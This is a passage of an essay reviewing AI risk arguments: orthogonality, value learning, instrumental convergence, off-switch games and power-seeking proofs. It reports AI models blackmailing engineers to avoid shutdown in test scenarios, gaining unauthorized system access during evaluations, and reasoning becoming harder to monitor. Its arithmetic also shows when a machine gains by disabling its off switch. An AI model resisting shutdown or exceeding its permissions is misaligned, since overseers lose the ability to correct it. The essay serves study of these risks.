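*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) had already named this idea the orthogonality thesis and stated it more carefully. The thesis is that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He included "almost" because a very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long.

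Bostrom relied on a different part of Hume's philosophy, the view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. This is a claim about psychology, whereas the gap between "is" and "ought" concerns whether statements about what ought to be follow from statements about what is. Someone could accept the gap and still think that anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong will feel some pull against it.

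Bostrom gave three ways the orthogonality thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong about motivation. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its moral beliefs produce. It might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it. Or engineers might build a system so alien that it has no clear equivalent of beliefs and desires but is still very good at bringing about a given result.

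The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible. Bostrom added in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy in practice. It also does not establish which goals builders will in fact produce. For example, a programmer could write a navigation app that uses excellent maps to find the slowest way home. That possibility proves that good maps do not guarantee good routes, but it gives drivers no reason to worry about the app they have.

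An argument from orthogonality to danger therefore also needs a premise about which goals are likely. Bostrom offered one when he suggested that human minds form a tight cluster in the space of possible minds, so that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close together and an artificial mind could be much further from both. He also thought an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi, would be easier to build than one with anything like human values.

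That was a reasonable expectation if people were going to write the goals by hand. It looks weaker for language models, since one trained on most of what people have published will more readily discuss fairness than pursue a goal about sand. In a passage that MIRI excerpted, Bach rightly said that the human desires for power and self-preservation come from primate evolution rather than from intelligence. But a machine that learns from human writing may still pick up some human motives, both good and bad.

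### Whether reason brings goals of its own

Moral realists believe that there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion, and some realists also believe that anyone who fully understands such a fact is moved to act on it. If both claims are true, a superintelligence might be good because it would understand everything, including right and wrong, better than people do.

Bostrom replied that even if moral facts exist and understanding them motivates action, high intelligence in his sense need not bring that understanding. He used the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no stand on that, but said the man could still be a superb planner. Likewise, a machine might lack whatever faculty people need to grasp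 moral facts, and a moral realist could call it irrational, but it could still be very good at achieving its goals.

The reply depends on a clean distinction between choosing means and choosing ends, which Petersen (2016) disputed in *Superintelligence as superethical*. He started from a premise Bostrom accepts, that nobody can write out a complex goal in full, so a superintelligence would have to learn it. Even "maximize paper clips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that will never hold paper because the paper and the people who used it have also been turned into clips. If a clip must have some chance of being useful, Petersen remarked, the machine becomes considerably less threatening.

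Petersen argued that people seem to learn new final goals. Scrooge, for example, comes to value good cheer above money, and readers think he has improved. The objection is that if a machine changes its final goal for a reason, the reason must appeal to a deeper standard, which was then its real goal all along, and if it changes the goal for no reason, it has not learned anything. In Petersen's view the standard is coherence, the fit among all of somebody's goals and beliefs, which can guide reasoning but is too formal to count as a goal itself. A machine that settles its final goals by looking for coherence is reasoning about them, and ethics could enter through that reasoning.

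He turned Parfit's example against Bostrom too, using a case from the philosopher Sharon Street. Street imagined a woman called Hortense who has the same indifference to future Tuesdays and books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save on the anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. Bostrom thinks that capable agents protect their final goals from change, so by his own standard Hortense is a bad planner, because her goals seem to change twice a week.

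This is a good argument against one strange preference, but its scope is narrow. Petersen conceded that coherence may not be enough, since the philosopher Allan Gibbard had pointed out that a Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible could be perfectly coherent. Petersen hoped that some further beliefs, which any superintelligence would hold, would make up for this. The example of Scrooge also helps the argument less than it seems to, because Scrooge had loved a sister and lost a fiancée long before the ghosts arrived, so he already had attachments to reconcile with his other goals. A paper-clip maximizer that made its goals coherent in the same way might end up with only a very precise definition of a paper clip.

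Petersen claimed only that ethical superintelligence was more likely than Bostrom allowed, and Yudkowsky's first argument does not rule that out. Yudkowsky was even willing to let an AI do its own moral reasoning, but he thought somebody would have to define the framework for it first.

### Better ethics by evolution, and destruction as stupidity

Two other contributors to the 2015 Edge question thought machines would come to behave well without anyone defining a framework for it. Dirk Helbing, who studies complex social systems at ETH Zurich, wrote that thinking machines would eventually follow ethical principles, and that it might be bad for people to choose those principles. If machines were as self-interested as people, he argued, they would reproduce our crime, crises and wars. He preferred to let them "evolve their own, superior ethics". He thought they would probably learn to cooperate,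 to take others into account, and to value diversity because it helps innovation and makes systems more resilient.

Helbing and Yudkowsky hoped for similar things. Yudkowsky did not want silicon minds to be the slaves of carbon ones forever, and his future A is extremely diverse. They differed over how to get there. Helbing's reasons for cooperating are all about its usefulness, and an agent with almost any goal can accept them as long as its partners have something to offer. He also needed a standard for calling the new ethics superior. If the standard is ours, people have determined the ethics after all, and if it belongs to the machines, a paper-clip maximizer would also consider its own ethics an improvement.

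Evolution offers little guarantee of good goals either. Omohundro credited human survival to cooperation, which he thought people achieve internally through moral emotions and externally through laws and markets. But he also mentioned that ours is the only surviving species of at least 27 human species. Cooperation within a group evidently does not protect those outside it. Omohundro concluded that designers would have to deliberately extend both the emotions and the institutions to machines.

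Alexander Wissner-Gross, a scientist and entrepreneur, expected intelligent machines to seek freedom of action. In *Engines Of Freedom*, his Edge reply, he called destructive behaviour "highly unintelligent" because it is usually hard to reverse and so reduces future freedom of action. He also thought such machines should have great empathy for people, since understanding our feelings would help them reach goals that require working with us.

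A machine that is unsure what it will need later does have a reason to keep its options open, and forests, cities and people are hard to replace. But draining a marsh is also hard to reverse, and it gives the farmer more choices about what to plant while leaving the frogs with fewer options. Whether an irreversible act reduces freedom depends on whose freedom one counts, which is a question about goals. Wissner-Gross's machines behave well partly because he has already given them a goal, the pursuit of freedom, and called it intelligence. The argument from empathy has a similar weakness, because a con artist also has to understand the victim's feelings.

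The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 20* quotes at length, made a better objection from the same observation. Davis wrote that an AI that can manipulate people must understand what they consider moral, and that if it understands morality, it is hard to see why getting it to comply would be technically difficult. He suggested choosing some admirable people who are dead, so that the AI cannot manipulate their opinions, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

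Davis was right that understanding would come fairly easily, and today's developers do something like what he proposed when they write down principles for a model and train it to follow them. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, explained why understanding may not be enough. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they do not conclude that they should give up contraception. Davis's instruction would work only if the machine were already disposed to follow instructions as people intend them. Yudkowsky's second argument is that it is hard to tell whether training has produced that disposition.

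### The smiling faces

Yudkowsky imagined designers who build an algorithm that learns values from examples, and who label scenes of happy, smiling people as valuable. At first the AI makes people smile, and the method seems to work. Then the AI becomes clever enough to invent molecular nanotechnology, and it covers the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces.

Suppose the designers use 10,000 labelled cases. In 5,000, people are happy and a smile is present, and in the other 5,000, people are unhappy and no smile is present. At least two rules fit these labels perfectly.

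| Situation | Cases in the data | Value if happiness counts | Value if smiles count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy people, smiling | 5,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Unhappy people, no smile | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Happy people, no smile | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A smile, nobody happy | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A learner that weighs the rules by probability uses Bayes' rule:

odds after the data = odds before the data × P(labels | happiness rule) / P(labels | smile rule)

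If the people who do the labelling make a mistake in 1% of cases, each case multiplies the odds between the two rules by 0.99/0.99, or by 0.01/0.01 where the label is a mistake, because both rules always predict the same label. Both ratios equal 1, so the odds are unchanged after 10,000 cases. If the learner starts with odds of two to one in favour of the smile rule, perhaps because smiles are easier to detect, it ends with the same odds. A million more cases of the same kind would not help. Testing the learner on cases held back from training would not help either, because both rules give the right answers there too.

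The first stage of the story follows from the top half of the table. While the AI can only tell jokes and run errands, the way to get a smile is to make somebody happy, so both rules lead to the same actions. Suppose this takes an hour per person. Later the AI learns to make a million microscopic faces in an hour. Those faces are worth nothing under the happiness rule, but they raise its hourly score under the smile rule from 1 to 1,000,000. Its values need not have changed when it switched to making faces. It had gained a new action, which falls in the one row of the table where the difference between the rules is dangerous.

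Greater intelligence does not correct the error, for the reason given in the first argument. A more intelligent AI may know that its designers meant happiness, but knowing this does not change what it is scored on, which is still smiles.

The story is less far-fetched than it sounds, at least as an account of what people might try. Soares recounts that in 2001 the researcher Bill Hibbard proposed training a simple system to recognize happiness from faces, voices and body language, then building an intelligent machine to produce as much happiness as possible. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. Soares also describes a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design a circuit that oscillates. In a simulation with only the features that people considered relevant, the algorithm would have produced an ordinary oscillator. On the actual hardware,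 it used the tracks of the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

Adding a few cases in which the rules disagree would be enough to identify the happiness rule, which the first 10,000 cases could not do. The designers might add ten, such as a smiling doll labelled worthless or a contented person with a straight face labelled valuable. If all ten labels are correct, each case favours the happiness rule by 99 to 1, and together they multiply the odds by 99¹⁰, or about 90 billion billion.

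But designers have to think of the examples that rule out wrong interpretations. Soares found it entirely plausible that they would leave out mechanical figures that imitate happiness, because such figures so obviously don't count. Even if designers included these figures, they would still need to exclude a rule that requires only that a living person smiles and feels pleasure, since that rule would permit drugging everyone.

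Soares suggested that a machine could look for such gaps itself and ask about them, much as Russell's would. But he noted that a machine that doesn't yet know what people care about can't tell which gaps matter. It might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about differences in elevation, and the programmers might lose interest before it asked whether the smiling things need brains.

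A machine could also get worse at its task because it has come to understand the world better. Soares imagined programmers who train a system to make diamond, using scenes labelled by how many carbon atoms have the right bonds. The system then discovers nuclear physics, and its new picture of the world contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic thing called a carbon atom. Unless it can work out that the labels referred to nuclei with six protons, it may conclude that no likely future contains any diamond.

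The smiling-faces example is weakest in assuming that the learner has little to go on besides its labelled cases. When those cases fit two rules equally well, the prior odds determine which one it learns. A language model begins safety training with odds already shaped by an enormous amount of text, including many accounts of fake smiles and hidden grief. It would be surprising if such a model confused happiness with a facial expression. Researchers can now measure how well this prior knowledge protects people in less obvious cases.

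### How far alignment training carries over

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from across the industry, including Claude, sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced Claude's behaviour largely to a gap in its training. The great majority of Claude 4's training in good conduct consisted of ordinary chat, in which the model has no tools to act with. This worked well enough for a chatbot, but it didn't cover situations in which the model could send emails. The researchers think that in those situations the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction in which AIs behave badly. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

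The researchers first tried training on cases like those in the test. They generated about 10,000 examples, or 30 million tokens (the word fragments that models read), in which an assistant faces a very similar temptation and resists it. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing somebody for a crime. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values and ethics reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

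Then they tried conversations in which a user has the ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. In these conversations, the model has nothing to resist and no tools to use. Just 3 million tokens of them improved performance on the test as much as the larger set did.

The two kinds of training did equally well on the test but differed in a broader automated audit. The model trained on giving advice had the best overall score for misbehaviour, while the researchers found that training on test-like cases did not reduce misalignment on held-out audits. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

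The experiment has the same structure as Yudkowsky's example, without the nanotechnology. Two rules fit the same test, and people could tell which one a model had learned only by looking outside that test. The experiment also gives some support to his first argument. The versions of Sonnet 4 shared nearly all their knowledge of the world, yet a little extra training reduced misbehavior from more than a fifth of cases to almost none.

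But the advice data fits poorly with Yudkowsky's argument. In his account, designers get exactly the behaviour they train for and lose it when the situation changes. Here, a small dataset about other people's problems improved how a model behaved when it had tools and faced temptations itself. Documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), combined with stories about admirable AIs, had a similar effect and cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think that teaching reasons works better than teaching actions alone, though they say they do not fully understand why several of their methods work.

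Seven months later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) was less encouraging about how typical these successes are. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, he reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues tested many datasets and reported which generalized best, while Lindsey described what usually happens.

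Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report further hopeful evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for ways to train away ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, all ten faults already had good tests, whereas the designers in the smiling faces example do not know that there is anything to test for.

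### Having to succeed on the first try

Yudkowsky thought that having to get the first smarter-than-human system right should produce "terrified screams" from anyone who knows the field. He argued that good behaviour from a weak system does not show what the same system will do once it is powerful, and that a powerful system with the wrong goals will probably achieve them, leaving no second attempt. Researchers also had no way to test proposed solutions, because the algorithms of 2015 were too simple to exhibit most of the difficulties he foresaw.

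The obvious answer is to go gradually, which on this view gives developers dozens of tries. They release a system somewhat more capable than the last, find its faults while the damage is still limited, and correct them before building the next.

That is roughly what has happened so far. Current models show many of the faults that Yudkowsky could only predict, so researchers can study those faults experimentally, and his complaint about practice no longer holds in the form he gave it. Developers have also learned from real accidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security evaluations, and another in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. The company blamed its operational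 security and two faults in the models (motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task). It changed its practices within weeks. These failures were serious, but people could still correct them. Even so, Anthropic had already described both faults in earlier reports on its models, and knowing about them had not been enough to prevent the incidents.

Gradual deployment also leaves the same kind of gap as the smiling-faces data. People could still switch off or retrain every AI system observed so far. Under those conditions, a system that always behaves well would act the same as one that behaves well only while people can correct it, so further good behaviour does little to show which kind a system is. The difference might first appear in a system that could successfully resist correction.

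How much this matters depends on how much capability increases from one system to the next. If each increase is small, and early signs of a bad rule appear well before the system can act on it successfully, developers have a fair chance of catching it. If AI systems begin to design their successors and capability jumps, developers may miss it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said in the same passage that he remained very worried about future ones. He would have no reason to hold both views if he thought good results simply carry over from one generation to the next.

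Going gradually works only if people notice the early signs, which is becoming harder in one respect. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. His team now works on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. If those methods become reliable, they could also help with the 10,000 cases, because developers could look for signs of which rule a model had learned without first thinking of a situation where the rules disagree.

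## Subgoals that most goals produce

Omohundro argued in his Edge essay that part of an AI's behaviour is predictable even if it could have almost any goal, because some subgoals help with nearly every goal. Most systems, he wrote, will meet their goals better if they prevent people from turning them off, acquire more computing power, make copies of themselves and get more money. He called these subgoals rational drives. His claim applies to approximately rational systems that repeatedly improve themselves.

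His usual example was a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), he noted that roboticists often reassure nervous onlookers that they can always unplug the machine. But an unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot has a reason to stop anyone who tries to unplug it, and to kill them if they keep trying, because its utility function doesn't penalize murder. Money would pay for chess books and tutors, so the robot also has a reason to rob banks.

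Bostrom called his version of the idea instrumental convergence. He claimed that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would improve their chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He listed survival, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Few people would say that humans have a drive to file tax returns, even though filing helps them pursue other goals by keeping them out of trouble.

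### From self-improvement to self-protection

In his Edge contribution, Omohundro assumed that AI systems would improve themselves, but in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume in 2008, self-improvement was the first thing he tried to derive. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) is the transcript of a ten-minute talk in which he presented the argument.

The argument starts with a system that can change its own software or hardware. Self-improvement is unusually valuable to such a system, because finding a way to learn faster helps with everything it does afterwards. It is also unusually risky, because a change that subtly alters the system's goals will affect all its later actions too. A careful system will therefore study its own design before changing it. It will also write out its goals explicitly so that later versions keep working towards them.

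Writing out several goals means deciding how to weigh them. A robot that plays both chess and checkers has to know how much of one game to give up for the other, and a utility function records this. Omohundro then relied on a theorem from economics that says any agent that does not act as if it were maximizing expected utility can lose resources for nothing in return. In his example, somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis keeps driving in circles. Competitors and natural selection put pressure only on weaknesses that somebody is already exploiting, but a system that examines its own design can look for every weakness it might have.

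A system with an explicit utility function has a strong reason to protect it. If an arsonist gave a book-loving machine the goal of burning books, the machine would then work against everything it now values. Omohundro allowed three exceptions. The utility function might refer to its own stored contents, it might take up so much storage that deleting unused parts is worthwhile, or the system might benefit from adding a taste for revenge and showing it to its enemies to deter them. He derived self-protection and the acquisition of space, time, matter and energy last.

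Bostrom doubted the step about perfect rationality. Someone who never bets loses little by holding beliefs that a clever bookmaker could exploit, and correcting them takes effort. Greater intelligence is also not always worth the resources it requires. He gave the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. His doubts weaken the intermediate steps of the argument more than its conclusion, since a system does not have to be perfectly rational to work out that it cannot finish a job while it is switched off.

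Omohundro's October 2014 slides for *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* list six drives: self-protection, goal preservation, reproduction, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. His Edge essay includes self-protection, reproduction and resources (as computing power and money), but omits efficiency and goal preservation. Omitting efficiency does little harm to the argument, but goal preservation matters a great deal. If a machine protects its present utility function, its designers cannot count on correcting a mistake in that function later. The essay mentions that a machine might resist shutdown, but not that it might resist such corrections.

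### The arithmetic of an off switch

Suppose a machine has a single task and scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. It will succeed with probability 0.9 if it keeps running, but there is a 0.2 chance that somebody will switch it off first. It can prevent this, but doing so lowers its score by 0.01.

Leave the switch alone: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Prevent its use: 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89

An expected-utility maximizer prevents it. Neither line contains a term for fear, malice or a wish to live. Prevention is worthwhile as long as it uses up less than 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 in utility, so the machine would still choose it if it used up nearly 18 times as much as it does here.

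The calculation assumes that the machine has a fixed goal, plans far enough ahead for the shutdown to matter, has some means of preventing it, and does not value deferring to people. It also assumes that nobody else would finish the task. Changing any of these assumptions can reverse the result.

| Case | Leave the switch alone | Prevent its use |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Another machine would take over and succeed with probability 0.88 | 0.896 | 0.89 |
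| The machine finishes, or stops counting results, before anyone could reach the switch | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Prevention works half the time, and failure leads to certain shutdown | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Designers subtract 0.2 for tampering with the switch | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The case with the second machine shows that survival matters here only as a means to finishing the task. Bostrom similarly argued that software that can copy itself has less reason to protect any particular copy than to protect its goals.

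The machine whose attempts to tamper with the switch fail half the time leaves it alone because it would probably get caught. Once its chance of success exceeds about 81%, it does better by trying. Below that threshold, an observer could easily mistake its caution for obedience.

The penalty for tampering works because it is larger than 0.17, the difference between the two options. If the task were worth 10 instead of 1, the difference would be 1.79 and the same penalty would be far too small. Designers would therefore have to know in advance the most the machine could gain.

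They might instead reward the machine for being shut down, so that it has nothing to lose. A reward of 0.8 is too low, because leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.88, slightly less than 0.89. A reward of 0.95 is too high, because the machine does best by switching itself off immediately to get it. Only rewards between 0.85 and 0.9 avoid both problems, and that range moves whenever the machine revises its forecast of success. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes both in its definition of the shutdown problem, which is to build a machine that neither blocks the switch nor causes its use, and otherwise does its job well.

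### A reason to let people decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) changed the assumption that the machine already knows its goal. Russell, one of the four researchers, had summed up the original problem by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The paper's solution was to make the robot uncertain about its goal, for example about whether anyone wants the coffee.

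In their game, a robot has a plan that is worth U to a person, but the robot does not know U. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait, and the person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A rational person lets it go ahead only if U is at least 0, so the robot's options are worth:

Act at once: E[U]

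Switch itself off: 0

Wait: E[max(U, 0)]

Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better if the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad for the person. Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that its plan is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the person will stop the plan if it is bad.

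The earlier calculation treated a shutdown as just an obstacle, like a power cut. In the game, the robot can infer from a shutdown that the plan was bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that without this connection, when the robot believes that the person presses the switch at random, it never does better by waiting than by choosing the better of its other two options.

People are not perfectly rational, however. If the person in the example makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot should wait only if e is below one third. If the robot becomes 99% sure that its plan is good, acting at once is worth 9.7, and the robot should defer only to someone who is wrong less than 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. That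 seems right for a toddler, but a machine far more capable than people, and confident of its own judgement, might reason about adults in the same way.

Later work found further limits. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot too unsure of what people want will defer so often that it is not much use. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that an AI can have new reasons to disable the switch when it and the person each see only part of the situation. For example, a robot that has seen smoke under a neighbour's door might expect its owner, who has not seen the smoke, to stop it from breaking in.

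The game also starts with a robot whose objective is to serve the person, and giving a machine that objective is most of what Yudkowsky meant by value loading. The result still shows that resistance to shutdown does not follow from rationality alone.

### Whether the argument projects human psychology

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker asked why an AI would ever want to disable its safeguards. He answered that people who imagine this project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Being smart is not the same as wanting something, he argued, and natural selection produced despots and psychopaths by shaping the brains of one species of primate. He found it telling that many forecasters never imagined AI developing along what he called female lines, able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

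The biologist Mark Pagel made a related argument in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* (2015). He wrote that computers do not mind being switched off, because only things that want to stay alive or reproduce have self-interest. Baumeister, another psychologist, made a similar argument, which his title states in full: *Machines Think but Don't Want, and Hence Aren't Dangerous* (2015).

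Pinker and Omohundro disagreed less than it seems. Pinker wrote that goals are "extraneous" to intelligence, which is close to the orthogonality thesis, and Omohundro had put that thesis on one of his slides. Neither thought that intelligence produces a lust for power, but power can be useful to a machine that has no lust for it. Pinker asked why a machine would want to disable a safeguard. In the arithmetic, the reason is that disabling it gives a higher value, 0.89 rather than 0.72.

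A year later, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduced Omohundro's argument to the observation that if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play while turned off, you should try to stay on. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this, although members of his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to shout objections.

The reply deals with the charge of projection, but not with a better objection. Evolution gave animals goals that persist across very different situations, and engineers may have no reason to build machines like that. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, makes this case about chess programs. A chess program searches through moves on a board, and its goal has no meaning outside that search. Stopping someone from unplugging it is not among the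 moves it considers, so a faster computer would only make it play better chess.

This is correct about chess programs, but Omohundro's robot already makes plans involving plugs, money and people. Today's AI agents are more like the robot in this respect. An agent that can run commands on a computer may well be able to stop the process that would shut it down.

In published tests, some recent models have acted to avoid shutdown or replacement in constructed scenarios, sometimes by blackmail. These tests cannot show the motive, or whether "motive" is the right word. A model might have worked out that it could not finish its task if it were shut down, as Omohundro predicted. Or it might have continued a familiar kind of story in which the AI fights back, which is close to the explanation Kutasov and colleagues favoured for Claude. The difference matters for safety because training on better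 stories might correct a habit learned from fiction, but would not remove an incentive that comes from the task itself.

### Proofs about resources and options

Researchers have also tried to prove versions of Omohundro's claim. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modelled a universe divided into separate regions. An agent's total utility is the sum of its utility from each region, and it can use resources from one region to act in another. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, can extract more resources from that region than it uses in the process, and needs those resources to achieve a better result elsewhere. Then every optimal strategy includes taking resources from that region. The same is true if the agent does care about the region, as long as it gains more utility elsewhere than it could lose there.

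They illustrated this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, which ruins the bit forever, or spend a unit to change a 0 to a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It burns nearly every bit in a region it does not care about, while in one it does care about, it sets some bits to 1 and burns nearly all the others. In either case, people living in the region with their own preferences about its bits would be unlikely to get their way.

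The model also gives reason to doubt two common reassurances. An agent that can profitably take resources from both Earth and space has no reason to choose between them, so the abundance of resources in space would not by itself lead a powerful AI to leave Earth alone. In the model, AI systems would rather trade with people than rob them only while trade yields more than force.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admitted that their theorems would seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The agent in their model always finds the best strategy and is not part of the universe it acts on. They could therefore represent its death only crudely, for example by adding a state in which its actions have no effect.

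*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) dealt with shutdown more directly. It measured an agent's power in a state by how well the agent could do from there, on average, across many possible reward functions. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has been shut down averages 1/2, because it can only stay where it is. An agent that can move to the better of two states and stay there averages 2/3.

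Suppose an agent must choose between a path that leads to shutdown and one that leads to a choice of three other final states, and it cares only about where it ends up. With random rewards, each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best, so the agent does best to avoid shutdown under three quarters of the reward functions. Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind for environments in which the options after one action include a copy of the options after another. They offered this as an answer to the charge of anthropomorphism, since the tendency comes from the structure of the environment and does not require a human-like instinct.

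But the three-quarters figure is a share of all reward functions, and developers do not pick reward functions at random. A machine rewarded only for being off will take the path to shutdown. The theorems also describe optimal behaviour, and Turner and colleagues left extending them to what real systems learn for later work.

### How much power, and at what cost

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepted the assumption of random goals and still found much less convergence than Bostrom had. He distinguished what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, for example, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail.

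Gallow imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asked which choices she would make more often than chance. He found that she would favour choices that leave less to luck, preserve her desires and give her more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. For example, if Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay her. His result about later choices resembles that of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow denied that having more choices amounts to power in the ordinary sense.

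Omohundro could reply that nobody would build most of the agents in Gallow's sample. In a post on the Self-Aware Systems site, he had already set aside "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, as irrelevant to most real systems. People build machines to do things, and a machine that is off usually can't do them. The reply is fair, but it means giving up the idea that we can predict these subgoals without knowing anything about the final goal. And if the builders' choices matter, the builders could choose modest goals.

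Modest goals may not stop a machine from seeking more resources. Bostrom described an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paper clips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly, since each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. It would stop only if checking had a drawback or it had something better to do. So designers would need to limit both the goal and the effort a machine puts into it.

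Philosophers also disagree about goal preservation, the drive missing from the Edge essay. Gallow found some support for it, but Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require it. They reason that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so dropping it is not a failure to pursue any goal the agent has. They may be right about what counts as irrational, but their argument is less reassuring as a prediction of what machines will do. A machine that judges possible futures by its present utility function will still give a low score to those in which it has a different one.

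Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raised the most important difficulty, which is how far agents would pursue power. The argument for catastrophe requires that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently, a much stronger claim than that power would help many agents, or even that they would pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

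Both comparisons assume an agent with some concern for people, but a little concern may not be enough to protect them. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, concern protects a region only if it outweighs what the agent could gain by stripping the region of resources. Countries also have rivals that can fight back, and a superintelligence might not. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much a trained machine cares about people and how much it could gain by ignoring them, neither of which anyone has measured.

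Thorstad offered some evidence that machines would care enough. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, and gave good moral reasons. But a good answer in a chat is weak evidence about how an agent with tools will act, as Anthropic found with Claude. Thorstad's stronger point was that no known case of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to the severity that a catastrophe would require. His examples include a simple agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. It had the wrong goal, but it could not have gained anything by harming people.

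## Three proposals for keeping control of advanced AI

Contributors who saw a danger in advanced AI meant different things by controlling it. Bostrom wanted researchers to learn how to control a superintelligence's goals. Omohundro also wanted to limit what it can break into, and Dietterich wanted to limit what it can pass on to the machines it designs. Pinker thought ordinary engineering would be enough.

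### Recruiting before the problem is clear

Bostrom began by complaining that people form opinions on this subject too quickly. He then remarked that machines were still very bad at thinking outside a few narrow domains, and added four numbered claims:

1. Machines will probably become better at thinking than people one day.
2. There is little information about when, so people should spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates.
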